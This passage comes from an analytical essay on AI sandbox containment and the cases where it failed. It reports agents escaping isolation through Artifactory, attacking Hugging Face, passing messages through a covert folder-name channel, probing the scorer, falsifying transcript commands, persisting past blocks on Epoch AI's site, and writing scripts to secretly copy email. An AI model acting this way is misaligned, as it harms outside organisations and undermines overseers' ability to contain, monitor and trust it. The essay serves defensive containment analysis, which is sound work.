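The paper gives a third figure for Opus 4.5, 56%, and contrasts it with 100% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. It describes the 56% as a share of runs, but that matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 out of 18). The 100% is also the share of tasks solved at least once. The share of successful runs rose from 52% to 84%.

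Part of that increase probably comes from the higher token limit. Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens, and success in the first round rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the newer model's improvement from the effect of the extra tokens.

On the other hand, 84% may understate what Mythos Preview can do. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the model's attack damaged it. Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's access. On a shared machine, though, a crash could also stop other people's programs. In 18 runs across the newer models, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, not just the container.

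### What the benchmark leaves out

Every container in the benchmark has a known weakness, so the scores measure how often a model can exploit an existing weakness, not how often real containers have one. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, every success in the first round relied on a known configuration mistake or a published flaw, and the tests uncovered no new weaknesses. The AI Security Institute also keeps a private set of tasks.

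The benchmark excludes escapes from a hypervisor, hardware side channels and attempts to persuade people to help. In its tests, nobody monitors the container or tries to stop the model. The results are a good reason to follow Marchand and colleagues' advice not to rely on an ordinary Docker container, but they don't show how well a patched microVM with a monitor would contain a model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

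In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. To install software, an agent could contact Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages from outside and kept copies. OpenAI intended this setup to prevent uncontrolled connections and record what each model did on the network. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI also intended the agents to be fully isolated from one another.

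The isolation failed. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used credentials already exposed online to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

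The agents were trying to pass their assigned tests, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Some of the tests seem to have been impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The two reports give different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the secret text that proves a task is solved, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check.

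METR's account is only partly independent. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, most with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that any removals important to its conclusions are noted in the text. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

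### The assumption that failed

OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but it needed to block indirect ones too. Artifactory, an allowed service that could reach more than its operator intended, left an indirect path open. Artifactory was part of the trusted computing base because the isolation depended on it.

The containers also failed on 9 July, when two agents separately gained administrator access to the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet from there, but it then got out through Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet the day before. A proof that the containers kept agents away from the host would have ruled out the administrator access, but not the path through Artifactory.

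For the message board, agents needed only the permissions they had for installing packages. They left messages in the names of folders in Artifactory's cache, which is a storage channel in Lampson's terms. METR notes that Artifactory wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating, so even a bug-free Artifactory could have carried the messages. An operator could close the channel by giving each agent its own copy of the packages.

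Fixing individual flaws didn't help for long. OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken over Artifactory. The company rebuilt the service, withdrew a shared credential and blocked the requests that the agents had exploited. ExploitGym's tasks resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

There had been earlier warnings. In May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in this way, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Unlike Schneider's monitors, which can end a run, this tool could only notify people, who had to recognise the danger themselves.

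A monitor also needs an accurate record of events, and the agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined showed, in some places, a different command from the one the agent had run, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR saw.

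### OpenAI's response

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and initially cut off all outbound connections from its research containers. It also required a microVM for every program in that environment and later removed Artifactory from it. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the internal research model that had led the attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release.

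Its new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single program, service or machine. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network control that compromised programs cannot change. The design no longer relies on the failed assumption that every supporting service will behave as intended.

OpenAI also points out that the agents were running without the safeguards in its products. In preliminary experiments, the usual product instructions and surrounding software made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure. That is a large improvement, but attacks could still happen. If one run in 100 led to an attack before, a 100-fold reduction would lower that to one in 10,000, and a million runs would still produce about 100 attacks.

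### Evaluations connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three companies traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get around restrictions.

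In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally gave the model internet access. The model exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta said this wasn't a sandbox escape. That is correct in the narrow sense that no barrier stood between the model and the internet, but the distinction did not protect the other company.

Anthropic identified three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, explains that in some of the year's incidents the models had been told they were in a simulation. A model that believes this may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. The network's actual limits differed from those described in the model's instructions.

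Such mistakes are much easier to rule out than an unknown flaw in Artifactory. Before a test starts, a small program in the same environment can try to reach several outside addresses and cancel the test if any of them answers. This would catch an open connection, though it wouldn't prove that no path exists. Comparing the actual firewall rules with the written policy could catch more, and neither check requires predicting what the model will do.

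### Incidents in October and November

Later cases also involved agents that kept looking for another route. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account on andreyex.ru based on reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They had to obtain the official answers to problems that were supposedly from a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the problems didn't exist.

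On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website. The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server's address and connected to it again. When the researchers blocked that connection, agents tried other routes. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The agents had internet access from the start, so the incident is better evidence that they persist than that they can escape a sandbox.

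In another case, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them, and that OpenAI disclosed the case on 18 November. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist planted instructions, but isn't sure. A sandbox with access to the user's email might have allowed such a script, because sending email is an ordinary use of that access.

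*AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) summarises a November study by Anthropic in which Claude models tried to escape in up to 32% of scenarios. The article's summary describes these as attempts, although its headline refers to escapes. Explicit rules against escaping reduced the attempts by 68% to 96%. Applied to the highest rate, that reduction would leave attempts in roughly 1% to 10% of scenarios, so an operator would still need a barrier that works when the model ignores the rules.

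### When searching for flaws becomes cheap

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies "can no longer guarantee" that agents won't escape their test environments. Such a guarantee probably never existed, since OpenAI's technical report describes layers of protection but no proof that they worked. Companies usually have only a record without known escapes, and the value of that record depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for them.

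Suppose a model has a 2% chance of escaping a sandbox in each run, independently of other runs. A test of five runs, like those in SandboxEscapeBench, will show no escape about 90% of the time. But an attacker who pays for 150 runs, at a dollar each, has about a 95% chance of at least one escape, and can also switch models or allow longer runs. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating failure at one token limit as evidence that no weakness exists.

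A sandbox's past security record becomes weaker evidence for the same reason. If a sandbox survived ten years of attacks by people, any remaining flaws probably took more effort to find than those people could put in. That record gives little assurance if finding flaws later takes a hundredth of the effort.

A failed search for flaws can be stronger evidence of safety when an AI does the searching, because it may find flaws that human reviewers would miss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a sandbox has an exploitable flaw, and a human review would find such a flaw half the time. If the review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to one in three. If an AI search would find the flaw 95% of the time and also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. However, the AI's detection rate is hard to estimate, especially since an attacker may have a better model next year.

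If a security proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no amount of searching will turn up a violation of the property it proves. A capable attacker will therefore look for a false assumption, such as a misconfigured network or a service with too much access. As searching gets easier, it becomes more important to keep the list of assumptions short and to check each one in the running system.

### AI as a tool for finding and fixing flaws

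Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities. Marchand and colleagues cite CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, on which AI agents succeeded in 20% of single attempts. The agents also discovered 34 vulnerabilities that the projects' developers hadn't known about. In 2024, an AI agent at Google found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Another example is Anthropic's reports to seL4's developers, which led to fixes in unverified configurations.

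Since the intrusion, OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. It plans to have agents regularly try to break the rules its research environment is supposed to enforce, because a rule that once held can fail after an unrelated change. OpenAI gives no figures for how many flaws its models have found or repaired, so readers can't yet judge how well this works.

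Defenders have some advantages, since they can search the source code before releasing a program, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find it, repair it and get the repair onto every machine. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container at OpenAI through a Linux flaw that was already public. A faster update might have prevented the escape, but discovering more flaws wouldn't have prevented it.

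Defenders can also repair a sandbox by replacing a component with a formally verified one, which removes a whole class of flaws at once. Writing the proof used to take experts years. If models can write such proofs for larger programs, as they now can for contest problems, easier search could help defenders more than attackers, at least where someone can state the policy precisely.

### A safety case for containment

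No single proof or test covers everything a sandbox depends on, so an operator needs a way to combine proofs and tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and researchers are now debating how to write them for advanced AI.

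A safety case for ExploitGym's containment could have started with the claim that no agent can reach the internet except to obtain approved packages. That claim depends on three narrower ones: the container has no direct internet connection, Artifactory fetches only approved packages, and no agent can change Artifactory's settings. An operator could support the first by checking the firewall. The other two are about Artifactory itself, a large program that nobody had proved correct, and anyone reviewing the case would have seen how heavily the containment depended on them.

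The safety case would also have given OpenAI's staff a reason to act on the early warnings. On 26 May, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, which contradicted the second claim. If OpenAI had a rule against running an evaluation while evidence contradicts its safety case, it could not have run ExploitGym until it replaced Artifactory or found a better argument for trusting it.
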